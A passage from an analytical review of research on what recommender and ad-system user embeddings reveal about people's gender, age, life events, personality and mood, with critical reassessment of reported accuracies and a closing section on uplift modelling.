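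Models sometimes encode traits that their task doesn't require. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, trained a network to classify faces by gender. A probe could then identify race from the network's internal representation with 62% accuracy, compared with 43% for always guessing the most common race. Gender and race were almost uncorrelated in the data, and the result was nearly the same when all the training faces were of one race.

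It's unclear how much of this carries over to recommenders. A photograph shows a face in detail whether or not the task needs it, and general visual features can encode race as well as gender. A plain matrix factorisation model is trained only on user IDs, item IDs and clicks, so it can't learn a trait that affects nothing in the log. A system that also uses search queries or device details has more ways to pick up traits irrelevant to its task.

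### Correlated, encoded and used

A trait is correlated with clicks if people who have it click differently. It is encoded if the user vector carries information about it. It is used if changing that information in the vector would change the model's predictions. Researchers often conflate these, but a good probe result alone shows only that the vector contains information correlated with the trait.

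A probe that predicts gender from film vectors may be detecting a taste for action films. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) tested a probe on representations that lacked the feature behind a concept. The probe still beat chance when a correlated feature was present, and its accuracy rose with the correlation. A taste for action films carries information about gender in the information-theoretic sense, so the leakage is real and may matter for privacy. But the probe's accuracy gives us no reason to think that the model has a separate concept of gender, and the training objective doesn't reserve a coordinate for one.

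Information can also be present but hard to extract. An encrypted message may fully determine the original text and still be useless to anyone who can't break the code. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a version of information that depends on the observer's computing power, and under this definition further computation can create usable information. The two arguments establish only that mutual information is above zero, so they don't show whether a simple probe would succeed.

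A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. If a direction in the vector space is at right angles to every item vector, moving a user along it changes no dot product, even if a probe can learn a lot from it. Plain matrix factorisation leaves little room for such directions, because each update moves the user's vector along an item's vector. Larger networks have more room for what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for interpreting neural networks, calls "leftover" information from earlier processing.

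To test whether a model uses the information, researchers change or remove it and see whether the model's output changes. The results have been mixed. *Probing Classifiers*, a 2021 review, describes one experiment in which the probed features affected the output and another, on properties such as parts of speech, in which they didn't always.

Recommenders show a similar gap between what the model encodes and what reaches the user. In *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*, Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026) tried to predict people's gender and age group both from their vectors and from the 40 films the system recommended to them. For some models trained to hide these traits, prediction from the vectors still had an AUC of about 0.6, while prediction from the recommendations was close to chance (0.5). Part of the gap may exist because classifiers struggle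 to learn from lists of films, and the trait may also have affected films ranked below the top 40. With an ordinary model and synthetic data, the amount the recommendations revealed about a person's group rose almost exactly in step with the amount the vectors revealed.

Their simplest baseline has no user vector, but its recommendations can still differ between groups. It recommends the most popular items that each person hasn't already chosen. If one group has already chosen most of the items it likes, the system will recommend those items more often to the other group. The lists then contain information about group membership, even though the system stores only each person's past choices.

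## How much about age, gender and life events can be read from user embeddings?

Traits that strongly affect clicks usually leave some trace in a click predictor's user vectors. The size of that trace is hard to predict from theory, so researchers have had to measure it, mostly on public datasets of film ratings and purchases. They can often guess gender and age from these vectors better than chance, and can sometimes identify people who have just had a baby. Many of the gains are modest, though, and a few disappear against a fairer baseline.

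### Guessing gender and age from film ratings

Many researchers have tried to guess personal traits from online behaviour, but few have studied recommenders. *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* (Hinds and Joinson, 2018) reviewed 327 studies, of which 241 tried to predict gender and 157 age. Accuracy for gender often reached 80% or more. However, most of the gender studies analysed language in tweets, blogs and similar texts. Only two used data from MovieLens, a film recommendation site that publishes its ratings for research.

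In 2012 Udi Weinsberg and three colleagues predicted people's gender from their film ratings with close to 80% accuracy. A year later the same four researchers asked how quickly a recommender could learn such a trait from a new user who preferred not to disclose it. Bhagat and colleagues started from matrix factorisation and added a number for each film and group:

$$r_{ui} = p_u \cdot q_i + z_{i,t} + \text{noise}$$

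Here $r_{ui}$ is user $u$'s rating of film $i$, $t$ is the user's group, such as women or men, and $z_{i,t}$ is that group's typical adjustment for the film. The system learns the adjustments from users who disclosed their group. When a new user rates some films, the system calculates which group makes those ratings more likely.

Recommenders often ask new users to rate a few films anyway, so the system can choose the most revealing ones. A simple strategy starts with the films where the two groups' adjustments differ most. A more elaborate strategy recalculates after every answer and picks the film whose rating should leave the smallest chance of a wrong guess.

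Bhagat and colleagues measured success by AUC, which other papers call AUROC. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random person with the trait than to a random person without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

With all of a person's MovieLens ratings, a standard classifier had an AUC of 0.865 for gender and 0.906 for telling people aged 18 to 35 from people aged 36 to 65. On a dataset of 992 Americans who rated 50 television programmes, the AUC was 0.778 for telling Republicans from Democrats and 0.756 for gender. The elaborate strategy for choosing which films to ask about came reasonably close to the full-history results with just 20 films. Its recommendations were about as good as when the system asked about films at random, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything. This was a simulation in which the system could only ask about films the person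 had already rated, and real users might not have seen the most revealing ones.

Film taste reveals gender because men and women differ quite a lot in the genres they say they like. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 630 people about 21 genres in *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems*. Among people with the same answers about other genres, the odds of being a man were 5.4 times as high for those who strongly liked action films as for those who didn't like them at all. The ratio was 4.9 for war films and 0.4 for romance. Almost three quarters of the participants were students or teachers, and most were under 36, so the exact ratios may not hold for other people.

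### Probing the user vectors of a film recommender

These classifiers used the ratings themselves. To find out how much of the information remains in a user embedding, Resheff and colleagues trained a recommender on a million MovieLens ratings by 6,040 people, without giving it anyone's age or gender. They then used probes to predict each person's gender and which of seven age groups they belonged to from user embeddings of three lengths.

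| Numbers in each user vector | Gender correct | Age group correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.0% | 41.3% |
| 20 | 77.6% | 44.2% |
| 50 | 77.8% | 44.9% |
| Baseline: always guess the largest group | 71.7% | 34.7% |

The longest vectors reduced errors on gender by about a fifth and errors on age by about a sixth. The vectors clearly contain information about both traits, but a probe that is wrong about gender for more than one person in five is a poor guide to any individual. Its 77.8% accuracy on gender is close to what Weinsberg and colleagues got from ratings. This suggests that a vector of 50 numbers keeps much of the information about gender, although the two experiments differ too much for an exact comparison.

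The longer vectors revealed more about people but made the recommendations worse. The recommender put the last film a person watched in its top ten for 3.05% of users with 10 numbers per user, but for only 2.65% with 50. Perhaps the longer vectors stored more of each person's history, including details that are useful to a probe but don't help predict the next film.

### Embeddings as sums of habits

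A probe can only find traits that someone thinks to look for, and it needs users whose trait is already known. In *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues at Amazon (2026) tried to avoid both limits with a method for breaking an embedding into parts that a person could name.

They begin with a simple model of shoppers. There is a set of behavioural modes, such as "dog owner" or "new parent", and each mode has its own typical purchases. Each person has a few of these modes in some proportion, and every purchase comes from one of them. If the user embedding is the average of the vectors of the products a person bought, then on average

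$$u \approx \sum_k w_k\, d_k$$

where $w_k$ is the share of the person's purchases that come from mode $k$, and $d_k$ is the average vector of the products people buy in that mode.

Suppose dog products have an average vector of (1.0, 0.0) and baby products an average of (0.6, 0.8). Someone who makes 70% of their purchases for a dog and 30% for a baby will have an embedding of about (0.88, 0.24).

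The hard part is working backwards from the embedding to the modes. If gardening products average (0.8, 0.4), then a person who buys 40% dog products and 60% gardening products also has the embedding (0.88, 0.24), and we can't tell these two people apart from their embeddings. Such coincidences are much rarer with 128 numbers instead of two. Usually only one short list of modes will fit a person's embedding well, so it makes sense to look for the shortest list that does.

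A sparse autoencoder does this for the whole population at once, without knowing the modes in advance. It calculates a set of weights from the embedding and then tries to rebuild the embedding from those weights:

$$\hat w = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,u + b), \qquad \hat u = W_{\text{dec}}\,\hat w$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction that may correspond to a mode, and there can be several times as many columns as there are numbers in the embedding. Training minimises

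$$\|\hat u - u\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j \hat w_j$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total weight, so the network learns directions that can describe each person using only a few.

A language model then names each direction. It reads the histories of ten people with a high weight on that direction and ten with no weight, and writes a name and a description of what sets the first group apart. One direction was named "Premium Dog Food Buyers". The model also gives a confidence score, and Kozaczuk and colleagues ignore directions with a low score.

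The formula for $u$ is exact, on average, only if the embedding is an average of product vectors or a simple transformation of one. For transformers, Kozaczuk and colleagues rely on the hypothesis that neural networks represent concepts as directions that add up. Researchers have tested this hypothesis mostly on language models. Kozaczuk and colleagues also allow modes of any size, so "pet owner" could be one mode or a hundred. This makes their general claim hard to refute, because almost any direction with a recognisable meaning could count as a mode.

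### A test with 75 known modes

Real shoppers' modes are unknown, so Kozaczuk and colleagues first created imaginary shoppers with known modes. A language model wrote descriptions of 75 modes, such as birdwatcher, home bartender and new parent. The researchers assigned each of 100,000 imaginary shoppers two to six modes in random proportions. Another language model then wrote each shopper's purchase history, typically about 55 orders, including some random purchases. The researchers turned each product name into a vector and averaged the vectors for each shopper.

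A mode counted as recovered if one of the autoencoder's directions aligned with the mode's average vector, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The autoencoder recovered about 80% of the modes from vectors of only 16 numbers, and all 75 from long vectors. Principal component analysis, a standard method whose directions must be at right angles to each other, never recovered more than 9%.

The team also trained a transformer recommender on the made-up histories and used its user embeddings, which are closer to what platforms use. The autoencoder recovered 73 of the 75 modes. Independent component analysis, an older method that looks for statistically independent signals, recovered 95% of the modes from the averaged vectors but only 59% from the transformer's embeddings.

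The autoencoder was less successful at estimating how much of each mode a person had. On the transformer embeddings, the cosine similarity between its estimated weights and the true ones averaged 0.58. A linear formula fitted to the true weights reached 0.78, which is roughly the best this kind of method could achieve. It is therefore easier to discover that a population contains birdwatchers than to estimate how interested a particular person is in birds.

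The researchers built the simulated people in this test as mixtures of a few modes, so the test shows that the method works if real people are like that, but not whether actual shoppers are.

### Finding new parents and people who have moved

To study real shoppers, Kozaczuk and colleagues used a public dataset of 1.8 million Amazon purchases by 5,027 Americans who had also answered a survey about life events. They counted how often each person bought from each of 1,864 product categories in each six-month period. They compressed these counts to 128 numbers, using a method closely related to matrix factorisation, and trained an autoencoder on them with 512 directions, of which about 23 were active at a time on average.

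To find a group, the system starts with a description in ordinary language. A language model scores each direction from 0 to 10 for relevance to that description, based on the direction's name. The system keeps the directions that score at least 5 and ranks people by their combined weight on them. No classifier is trained on the survey answers, which are used only to check the ranking.

The test covered two life events from 2021, becoming a parent and moving home. Of 4,373 people with a survey response for that year, 226 (5.2%) had become parents and 21.5% had moved. Across the two events, AUROC averaged 0.715 and lift averaged 5.3.

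Lift measures how much more common a group is at the top of a ranking than in the whole population. If 226 people, or 5.2% of the population, are new parents, lift is the share of new parents among the 226 top-ranked people divided by 5.2%. A random ranking would put about 12 new parents in the top 226 and have a lift of 1. A perfect ranking would have a lift of about 19.

The average lift of 5.3 combines very different lifts for the two events. Because 21.5% of people moved, even a perfect ranking of movers has a lift of only 4.65. The two lifts add up to 10.6, so the lift for new parents must be at least 5.9. If the ranking of movers was no better than chance, the lift for new parents was 9.6. So between 31% and 50% of the 226 people at the top of the new-parent ranking were new parents. That's far too uncertain to conclude that a particular person has a baby, but the list would be very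 useful to a company that sells prams.

Much of this success probably comes from purchases that clearly point to a new baby. The system used purchases from 2021 onwards, so for many parents the data included what they bought after the birth. Kozaczuk and colleagues don't compare the system with a simple count of baby products. In six other tests, the system used only purchases made before 2021 to predict who would later buy, for example, gardening, baby or pet products. Lift averaged 1.9 and AUROC 0.705. These groups were larger, which limits the possible lift. More than half of the people bought pet products, so even a perfect ranking for that group would have a lift below 1.9.

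The choice of events also makes the result look stronger. The researchers left out other events in the survey, including divorce and changing jobs, because too few people reported them or because they didn't correlate with changes in what people bought. The lift of 5.3 is therefore an estimate for events that show up in shopping, and it may be close to 1 for some others.

The sparse autoencoder matters less than the paper's title might suggest. Independent component analysis had a lower lift, 4.75, but an almost identical AUROC of 0.713. Repeating the naming step with a different language model nearly eliminated the autoencoder's lead in lift. More than one method can therefore extract the information about new parents from the embedding. The paper warns that this makes it easier for anyone who holds the embeddings and some example histories to infer sensitive facts.

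### Why the same method did badly on demographics

The shopping vectors came from compressing tables of purchases, not from a recommender trained to make predictions. To test trained recommenders, Kozaczuk and colleagues returned to the 6,040 MovieLens users. They trained two transformers, one to predict the next film in a person's history and one to fill in hidden films, and applied the same method to the resulting user embeddings.

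The system was fairly good at finding people with particular tastes, such as fans of Hitchcock or classic musicals (AUROC about 0.69). It was much worse at finding people by age, gender and occupation. On 14 such labels, which users had reported themselves, the average AUROC was 0.58 for one transformer and 0.60 for the other, and the lift was about 2.

The embeddings probably contain more information about age and gender than the Amazon system's average AUROC of 0.58 indicates. Bhagat and colleagues got an AUC of 0.865 for gender from the ratings of essentially the same people, and Resheff and colleagues' probes could read gender from much simpler vectors. Those classifiers learned from examples which films go with which gender. The Amazon system had no examples, so a language model had to guess from names such as "1990s B-movie action-thriller" which directions suited each demographic group.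 Its score therefore partly measures how well a language model can guess what people in a given occupation watch. The average also includes occupations, which probably affect film taste less than age or gender does.

The directions were harder to name here too. The researchers discarded about a third of them because the language model wasn't confident in its description, compared with 7% of the active directions in the shopping data. Some of the others reflected only how many films a person had watched. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter, 2026) found directions for women's clothing in a model trained only on who had rated which fashion products on Amazon, but it analysed the vectors of products, not shoppers.

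### What recommendation lists reveal

Outsiders rarely see a platform's embeddings, but they can sometimes see what it recommends. In *Gender In Gender Out*, Slokom, Özgöbek and Larson (2022) trained a classifier to predict users' traits from only the 50 items a recommender had chosen for them. They used two MovieLens datasets and one from the music site Last.fm. The classifier beat their baseline in every case, and they concluded that the lists contain a weak but consistent signal.

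For gender, this conclusion depends on an unsuitable baseline. The measure was macro-F1, the average of a classifier's separate scores for men and women. The baseline always guessed the more common gender, so on the larger MovieLens dataset, where about 72% of the users were men, it scored 0.84 on men, 0 on women and 0.42 overall. The classifier scored 0.496, but random guesses in the right proportions, 72% "man" and 28% "woman", would score about 0.5. By this measure the classifier did no better than chance, and the same is true of its gender scores on the other two datasets.

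However, the experiment can't show that such lists are safe. Even when Slokom and colleagues gave the recommender everyone's gender, the score on the larger MovieLens dataset rose only to 0.502. With 5,755 people and more than 3,600 films, the classifier may have had too few examples. The highest gender score, 0.535, came from a dataset of 845 people when the recommender had been given their gender.

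### What Facebook's ads reveal

Ads may reveal more, because people see so many of them. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, studied 435,314 ads that Facebook showed to 891 Australians between 2021 and 2023. The volunteers filled in a questionnaire about themselves and installed a browser plugin that recorded the ads. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, described each ad, summarised what each browsing session suggested about the person, and predicted six traits from all the summaries.

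The researchers compared the guesses with the most common answer in the Australian census, which makes some results look better than they are. Women are a slight majority in the census, but most of the volunteers were men, so guessing "female" for everyone was right only 36% of the time. The most common answer among the volunteers is a fairer baseline, and it can be calculated from the paper's figures.

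| Trait | Correct from ads | Largest group among the volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 74.9% | 63.5% |
| Age (7 groups) | 41.2% | 20.8% |
| Employment | 62.0% | 56.7% |
| Education | 44.9% | 42.0% |
| Preferred party | 39.9% | 37.1% |
| Income (12 groups) | 9.1% | 16.5% |

The model predicted age well, picking the right group twice as often as the baseline and missing by less than one group on average. The gain for gender was also substantial, but the gains for education and party were only about three percentage points. For income, giving everyone the same answer would have been right more often than the model, though the model's predictions were somewhat closer to the truth than the census guess.

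More capable models can probably infer more about users from the same ads. In a test of two models that are now old, using 100 single sessions with about seven ads each on average, Gemini 2.0 Flash identified gender correctly in 60% of cases and GPT-5 in 76%. Six human judges averaged 74%.

It's hard to say how much of this comes from a latent user model. Facebook asks people for their age and gender when they sign up, advertisers can target ads by both, and Meta's ad ranker takes demographics as an input. Ads for retirement homes might reach older people because the advertiser asked for them. The study shows that someone who can see a person's ads can learn their approximate age, but not that Facebook's system had to infer it. Party preference is a better test, since Meta removed the option to target ads by political belief in 2022, but the gain there is small.

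### One old dataset and few tests on live systems

The evidence from films is less varied than the number of papers suggests, because Bhagat, Resheff, Kozaczuk, Slokom, Roy and their colleagues all used the same MovieLens dataset. It covers about 6,000 people, mostly men, who rated films around the year 2000. If their tastes are unusually easy or hard to link to gender, the results of all five papers are skewed in the same direction.

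None of these studies probed the embeddings of a large live recommender. Kozaczuk and colleagues work for Amazon but used public data. Alipay came closest by probing its own embeddings, but they came from a model it had trained to describe people.

Production embeddings may well contain more than these results suggest. The MovieLens users rated an average of about 166 films each, whereas YouTube's model uses a few thousand watches per person. Its vectors are also far longer, and in the 2018 probes longer vectors revealed more. But a platform's users are much more diverse than a few thousand film enthusiasts, and patterns that hold in one country may not hold in another. Companies could check this fairly easily, because they have the embeddings and often know the age and gender that users gave when they signed up.

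## Do user embeddings encode personality and mood?

Platforms usually have users' ages to check an embedding against, but few ask users to take a personality test. Most of the evidence on personality comes from volunteers who took a test and also shared their data. In the best-known study of this kind, *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) predicted personality and other traits from Facebook Likes, using a method very close to matrix factorisation.

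### Facebook Likes compressed to 100 numbers

Kosinski and colleagues studied 58,466 American volunteers who had an average of 170 Facebook Likes each. A Like is a mark of approval for something on Facebook, such as a band, a brand or a joke. The researchers made a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, entering 1 where the person had liked the item and 0 everywhere else. They then used singular value decomposition to compress the table into a vector of 100 numbers for each person and each Like. This method works much like matrix factorisation, except that blank cells count as zeros.

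The researchers built these vectors without using personality scores. They then fitted a regression that predicts each trait from a weighted sum of the 100 numbers in a person's vector, and tested it on people left out of the fitting. This is in effect a linear probe on a user embedding, although the embedding was never used to make recommendations.

The probe distinguished African Americans from white Americans with an AUC of 0.95, men from women with 0.93, gay from heterosexual men with 0.88, and Democrats from Republicans with 0.85. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the probe relied on weaker clues, such as a Like for Britney Spears.

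The paper describes the result for gay men as correct discrimination "in 88% of cases". This figure is the AUC, which measures how often the model would pick out the gay man from a pair of one gay and one heterosexual man, not how many men it would label correctly in practice. By their Facebook profiles, 4.3% of the men in the study were gay, or 43 in every 1,000. Suppose we label the 43 men with the highest scores as gay. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, about 17 of those labels will be right and 26 wrong. Another 26 gay men will be labelled heterosexual, so 94.8% of the 1,000 men will have the correct label, compared with 95.7% if we label everyone heterosexual.

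The model is still informative, because 17 out of 43 is about nine times the rate in the whole group. In a country that persecutes gay men, its predictions could be enough to harm the people it flags, including the 26 who aren't gay. But it is far from identifying 88% of individuals correctly.

### How well Likes predicted personality

Psychologists most often describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Kosinski and colleagues had Big Five questionnaire scores for 54,373 people. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion, and no higher than 0.30 for the other three.

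When people took the same questionnaire twice, their openness scores correlated at only 0.50, so Kosinski and colleagues concluded that Likes are roughly as informative about openness as a test score. This is true of the test they used, which had only 20 questions for all five traits, but other short tests are more consistent. *Examining the Postdictive Validity of Self-Report Big Five Personality Traits* (Marengo and Settanni, 2024) used a ten-question Italian test and cites retest correlations of 0.79 to 0.90 for it.

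A noisy test also makes predictions from Likes look less accurate than they are, since no model can predict the random part of someone's answers. The usual correction is to divide by the square root of the retest correlation. This raises 0.43 to about 0.61, an estimate of the correlation between the predictions and the stable part of openness. By the same reasoning, the test score itself has a correlation of about 0.71 with that stable part, so the predictions are fairly close in accuracy to a mediocre test.

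### What a correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 reveals about one person

Later reviews give similar or lower figures. *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media* (Azucar, Marengo and Settanni, 2018) found average correlations across many studies ranging from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. *Digital data and personality* (2024) combined 534 results from 42 studies and found an overall correlation of 0.30. It also reviewed studies in which people rated someone else's personality, and those ratings correlated at 0.38 to 0.57 with that person's own answers.

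The newest and least favourable review, *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting* (Perla, Maran and colleagues, 2026), covered 41 studies and found that digital traces predict only about 5% of the variance in personality, a correlation of about 0.22. A study's rigour affected its reported accuracy more than the type of model or data did, which is a good reason to distrust the most impressive numbers. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* (Panfilova and Turdakov, 2024) mentions one system with a reported accuracy of 89% to 94% on all five traits, far above what the reviews would lead us to expect.

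To see what these correlations mean for one person, suppose a system has to say whether someone is in the more extraverted half of the population or the less extraverted half. A coin toss is right 50% of the time. If scores and predictions follow the usual bell curve, the system does somewhat better:

| Correlation | Variance explained | Correct half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 5% | 57% |
| 0.30 | 9% | 60% |
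| 0.40 | 16% | 63% |

Even at a correlation of 0.40, the system puts more than a third of people on the wrong side of the median. The typical error in a person's predicted score is only 8% smaller than it would be if the system guessed the average for everyone.

Personality predictions are more useful for selecting groups than for judging individuals. If an advertiser selects the tenth of users with the highest predicted extraversion, the group's average measured extraversion will be higher than the scores of about 70% of the population when predicted and measured scores correlate at 0.30, and 76% when they correlate at 0.40. Many people in the group will be quite reserved, but an advertiser who wants a more outgoing audience may not care. *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* used such differences between groups to test advertisements matched to personality.

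### Songs, films and ten years of Likes

Much of this research used written posts, photos and profile details. A click log has none of these and probably reveals less. Dhelim, Aung and colleagues (2021) report in *A Survey on Personality-Aware Recommendation Systems* that methods that infer personality from text are generally more accurate than those that use behaviour such as browsing or gaming.

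Music is the best-studied kind of content that recommenders handle. *Musical preferences predict personality* reports two studies with about 22,000 people each. In the first, people's reactions to unfamiliar music predicted their personality, especially openness and extraversion. These predictions were better than those from demographics alone. This comparison matters because Azucar and colleagues found that adding demographics improves personality predictions, so a model might appear to detect personality when it has mostly detected age and gender. The second study got similar results from Facebook Likes for musicians.

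In *Just the Way You Are*, Anderson, Gil and colleagues (2021) used three months of listening records from 5,808 Spotify users, covering 17.6 million songs, to predict the Big Five personality traits, and reported moderate to high accuracy. Spotify's recommenders learn from similar records, so they have access to the same information, but the study gives little evidence of how much of it a recommender's user vectors retain.

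The evidence from films is weaker. *SimUSER* (2025) describes a system that tests recommenders by having a language model imitate users. The system inferred people's Big Five scores from the films they had watched. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error fell from 0.279 with 10 films to 0.155 with 50, which the paper presents as reasonably good.

Whether an error of 0.155 is good depends on how much people's scores differ. Marengo and Settanni report the spread of scores among their volunteers. If those scores follow a bell curve, guessing the average for every volunteer would give an error of about 0.17 on the same scale. The comparison is rough because the two groups are different, but it suggests that 50 films revealed only a little about personality and that predictions from 10 films were worse than guessing the average.

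Marengo and Settanni also show that it takes a lot of data to predict personality usefully from behaviour, because each signal is weak and many have to be combined. They collected ten years of Likes from 601 Italians and grouped the liked pages into 20 topics. No topic had an average correlation above 0.15 with any trait. Extraverts were a little more likely to like nightclubs (0.12), and people high in openness liked arts organisations and theatres slightly more (0.11). No topic was noticeably related to agreeableness or emotional stability.

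These links were mostly stable over the ten years, so a platform could gradually accumulate them. One of the strongest was that conscientious people gave fewer Likes overall (a correlation of −0.15), which is a matter of activity rather than taste. Recommenders automatically record how active each person is, and some directions in the Amazon team's film embeddings reflected little else.

### Do the user vectors contain it?

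These studies show that people's behaviour contains some information about their personality. A recommender might still discard that information when it compresses the behaviour into a vector.

The Likes study provides the best evidence that compression preserves some information about personality. It reduced each user's Likes to 100 numbers, optimised only to reproduce the table of Likes, and these numbers still predicted openness with a correlation of 0.43. Matrix factorisation trained on similar data would probably preserve a similar amount, because it captures much the same patterns as the study's method.

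*Latent human traits in the language of social media* (Kulkarni, Kern and colleagues, 2018) used factor analysis, a relative of singular value decomposition, to summarise the word choices in 49,139 people's Facebook posts as five numbers per person. The method was given no personality scores, but the resulting factors correlated somewhat with the Big Five, mainly with extraversion and openness, and one factor marked by swearing correlated with low conscientiousness. The factors often predicted income, intelligence and Likes better than questionnaire scores did, and were nearly as stable over time.

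A method that only compresses behaviour can therefore find lasting differences between people that partly overlap with the traits psychologists use. The match was far from exact, though. Kulkarni and colleagues extracted five factors to compare them with the Big Five, although a standard statistical check suggested three.

Neither study used data from a recommender, and a recommender's log covers only the items it showed. If the system predicts that someone enjoys action films, that person will have few chances to reveal an interest in opera. The kind of content matters too. The Likes predicted gender with an AUC of 0.93, against 0.865 for the full film ratings in the study by Bhagat and colleagues. If personality follows the same pattern, a film recommender's vectors will reveal less about it than the Likes did.

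Published tests on trained recommenders are hard to find. None of the probes described earlier tested for the Big Five, although the experiment would take little work. The data that *SimUSER* used link people's film histories to their Big Five scores, so a researcher could train an ordinary recommender on the histories, fit a probe to its user vectors and compare the probe's predictions with guessing the average. A correlation of 0.2 to 0.3 for openness and extraversion, and less for the other traits, would be in line with the evidence so far.

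### Does the ranking depend on it?

Some researchers deliberately build personality into recommenders. In the systems that Dhelim and colleagues survey, new users typically answer a questionnaire, often of only five to ten questions, or software estimates their personality from other data such as their posts. The recommender then finds existing users with similar personalities and suggests what they liked. This helps most with new users, who have no history. These systems show that personality can help predict taste, but because their designers added it, they aren't evidence about what a click predictor learns without being designed to model personality.

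In the simplest models, raising someone's predicted openness must change the scores of some items at least slightly. A direction in the user vector has no effect only if it is at right angles to every item vector. That's impossible with singular value decomposition, because the item vectors together span all 100 dimensions. We might expect theatres and art festivals to move up, although this argument doesn't show which items move, or how far.

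That is a weak kind of use, because the model may represent only a taste for theatre, which open people tend to have, and it would treat a less open person with the same taste the same way. Large neural rankers can also ignore parts of their input, and none of the personality studies described here removed the relevant part of a user vector to see whether the ranking changed.

### Mood

Mood is much harder to find in a stored user vector than openness, because it may change within hours, while openness changes little in a year. Kosinski and colleagues predicted life satisfaction from Facebook Likes with a correlation of only 0.17. They suggested that the questionnaire answers partly reflected people's mood on the day, while Likes build up over a long period and can at best reveal how happy someone usually is.

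The same limit applies to the large platforms' embeddings. YouTube refreshes its vectors every 24 hours, so this morning's vector can't reflect this evening's mood. It could reflect a bad month if people watch different things during one. A passing mood would have to show up in the short record of recent activity that some rankers, such as Meta's, use together with the stored vector.

Even longer-lasting distress is only weakly related to what people listen to. Li and Ren (2026), in *How much can music listening habits tell us about mental health?*, analysed a survey of 736 people who described their listening and rated their own depression, anxiety, insomnia and obsessive–compulsive symptoms from 0 to 10. The best model used 42 facts about each person and explained 6.8% of the variance in depression, 3.2% in anxiety, and less than 1% in insomnia and obsessive–compulsive symptoms. Age was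 one of the 42 facts, so listening habits alone don't account for even these small figures.

The survey also asked whether music improves people's mental health. The best model predicted the answer correctly 74.7% of the time, compared with 74.5% for always guessing the most common answer. Li and Ren conclude that musical taste is of no practical use for judging an individual's state of mind.

A streaming service might do better. The people in the survey estimated how often they listened to each of 16 genres, whereas a service records every song and when it was played. The ratings were also crude, with one question per condition, and their noise limits how well any model can score.

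A more basic difficulty, which a better log wouldn't remove, is that the log records the song but not the reason for playing it. One person plays sad songs to get through a bad evening, and another plays cheerful ones for the same reason. Li and Ren cite research in which depression was related more to how people use music than to which genres they prefer. In a large Indian sample, unhealthy uses of music had a correlation of 0.39 with depression scores.

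Facebook activity may be a better predictor of problems with social media use itself. *Mining Digital Traces of Facebook Activity for the Prediction of Individual Differences* reports moderate success in predicting tendencies towards addiction-like use of social networks from data that included how often people posted and how many Likes they received. This is less surprising than predicting depression from songs, because the logged behaviour is part of the problem being predicted.

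A system that follows people within a session could also seem to detect mood when it has only learned the time of day. According to research cited in *Music we move to*, people play louder, more positive and more energetic music in the morning, and the quietest and slowest music at night. A recommender that switches to gentle songs at 11 p.m. might be responding only to the hour. To separate mood from time of day, researchers would need to ask people about their mood several times a day and check whether the recommender's internal state predicts the answers better than the hour does, which platforms could do.

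### Facebook's analysis of teenagers' emotions

The evidence is stronger that a platform's staff have deliberately studied users' emotions. In May 2017 *The Australian* reported on a leaked document that Facebook employees in Australia had prepared for an advertiser. According to the report, the document described how the company could work out from posts, photos and other activity when teenagers and young adults felt stressed, anxious or worthless. Facebook replied that it had no tools for targeting people by emotional state, and that the analysis used anonymous, aggregated data and was never used to target ads. It admitted that the research hadn't gone through its normal review.

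Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook (now Meta), gave a different account to a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025. She testified that the company identified when teenagers were feeling worthless or helpless and shared this with advertisers. In one example, a girl who deleted a selfie might then see an ad for a beauty product. Meta said her testimony was false. Neither side has published data that would settle the dispute.

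In both accounts, people set out to find emotions in posts and photos. A click predictor wouldn't need anyone to look for emotions. If its inputs included photo deletions, and people clicked on beauty ads more often after deleting a photo, ordinary training would raise the predicted click rate for those ads just after a deletion. The model would have no label for the girl's feelings, and its engineers might never notice the pattern.

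## Do click predictors find the people who are easiest to sway?

If a girl deletes a selfie and then buys make-up from an ad, the ad may have persuaded her, or she may have been about to buy make-up anyway. A model that predicts purchases treats these cases alike because it learns how likely people are to buy after seeing an ad, but not whether they would have bought without it.

### Likely buyers and persuadable buyers

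Suppose Ann has a 10% chance of buying a product without seeing an ad for it and an 11% chance after seeing one. Ben's chance is 1% without the ad and 4% with it. A purchase predictor ranks Ann first, because 11% is more than 4%. But the ad raises Ann's chance by only one percentage point and Ben's by three. Showing it to 10,000 people like Ben produces 300 extra sales, compared with 100 for the same number of people like Ann.

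The quantity that favours Ben is called uplift:

$$\text{uplift}(x) = P(\text{buy} \mid x,\ \text{ad}) - P(\text{buy} \mid x,\ \text{no ad})$$

Here $x$ is what the system knows about the person, which could include a user embedding. Uplift measures susceptibility to one particular ad. Someone can have high uplift without being gullible. Ben, for example, may have high uplift because he had never heard of a product he is glad to own.

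The ad auctions described earlier multiply each bid by a predicted response, so they favour Ann when bids are equal. An advertiser charged per sale could pay for 1,100 purchases by people like her, 1,000 of which would have happened without the ad.

### Learning from people who didn't see the ad

Nobody can observe Ben both with and without the ad, so companies compare people who see it with people who don't. They have to choose who sees it at random, because if the platform shows the ad mainly to people like Ann, viewers will buy more than non-viewers even if the ad does nothing.

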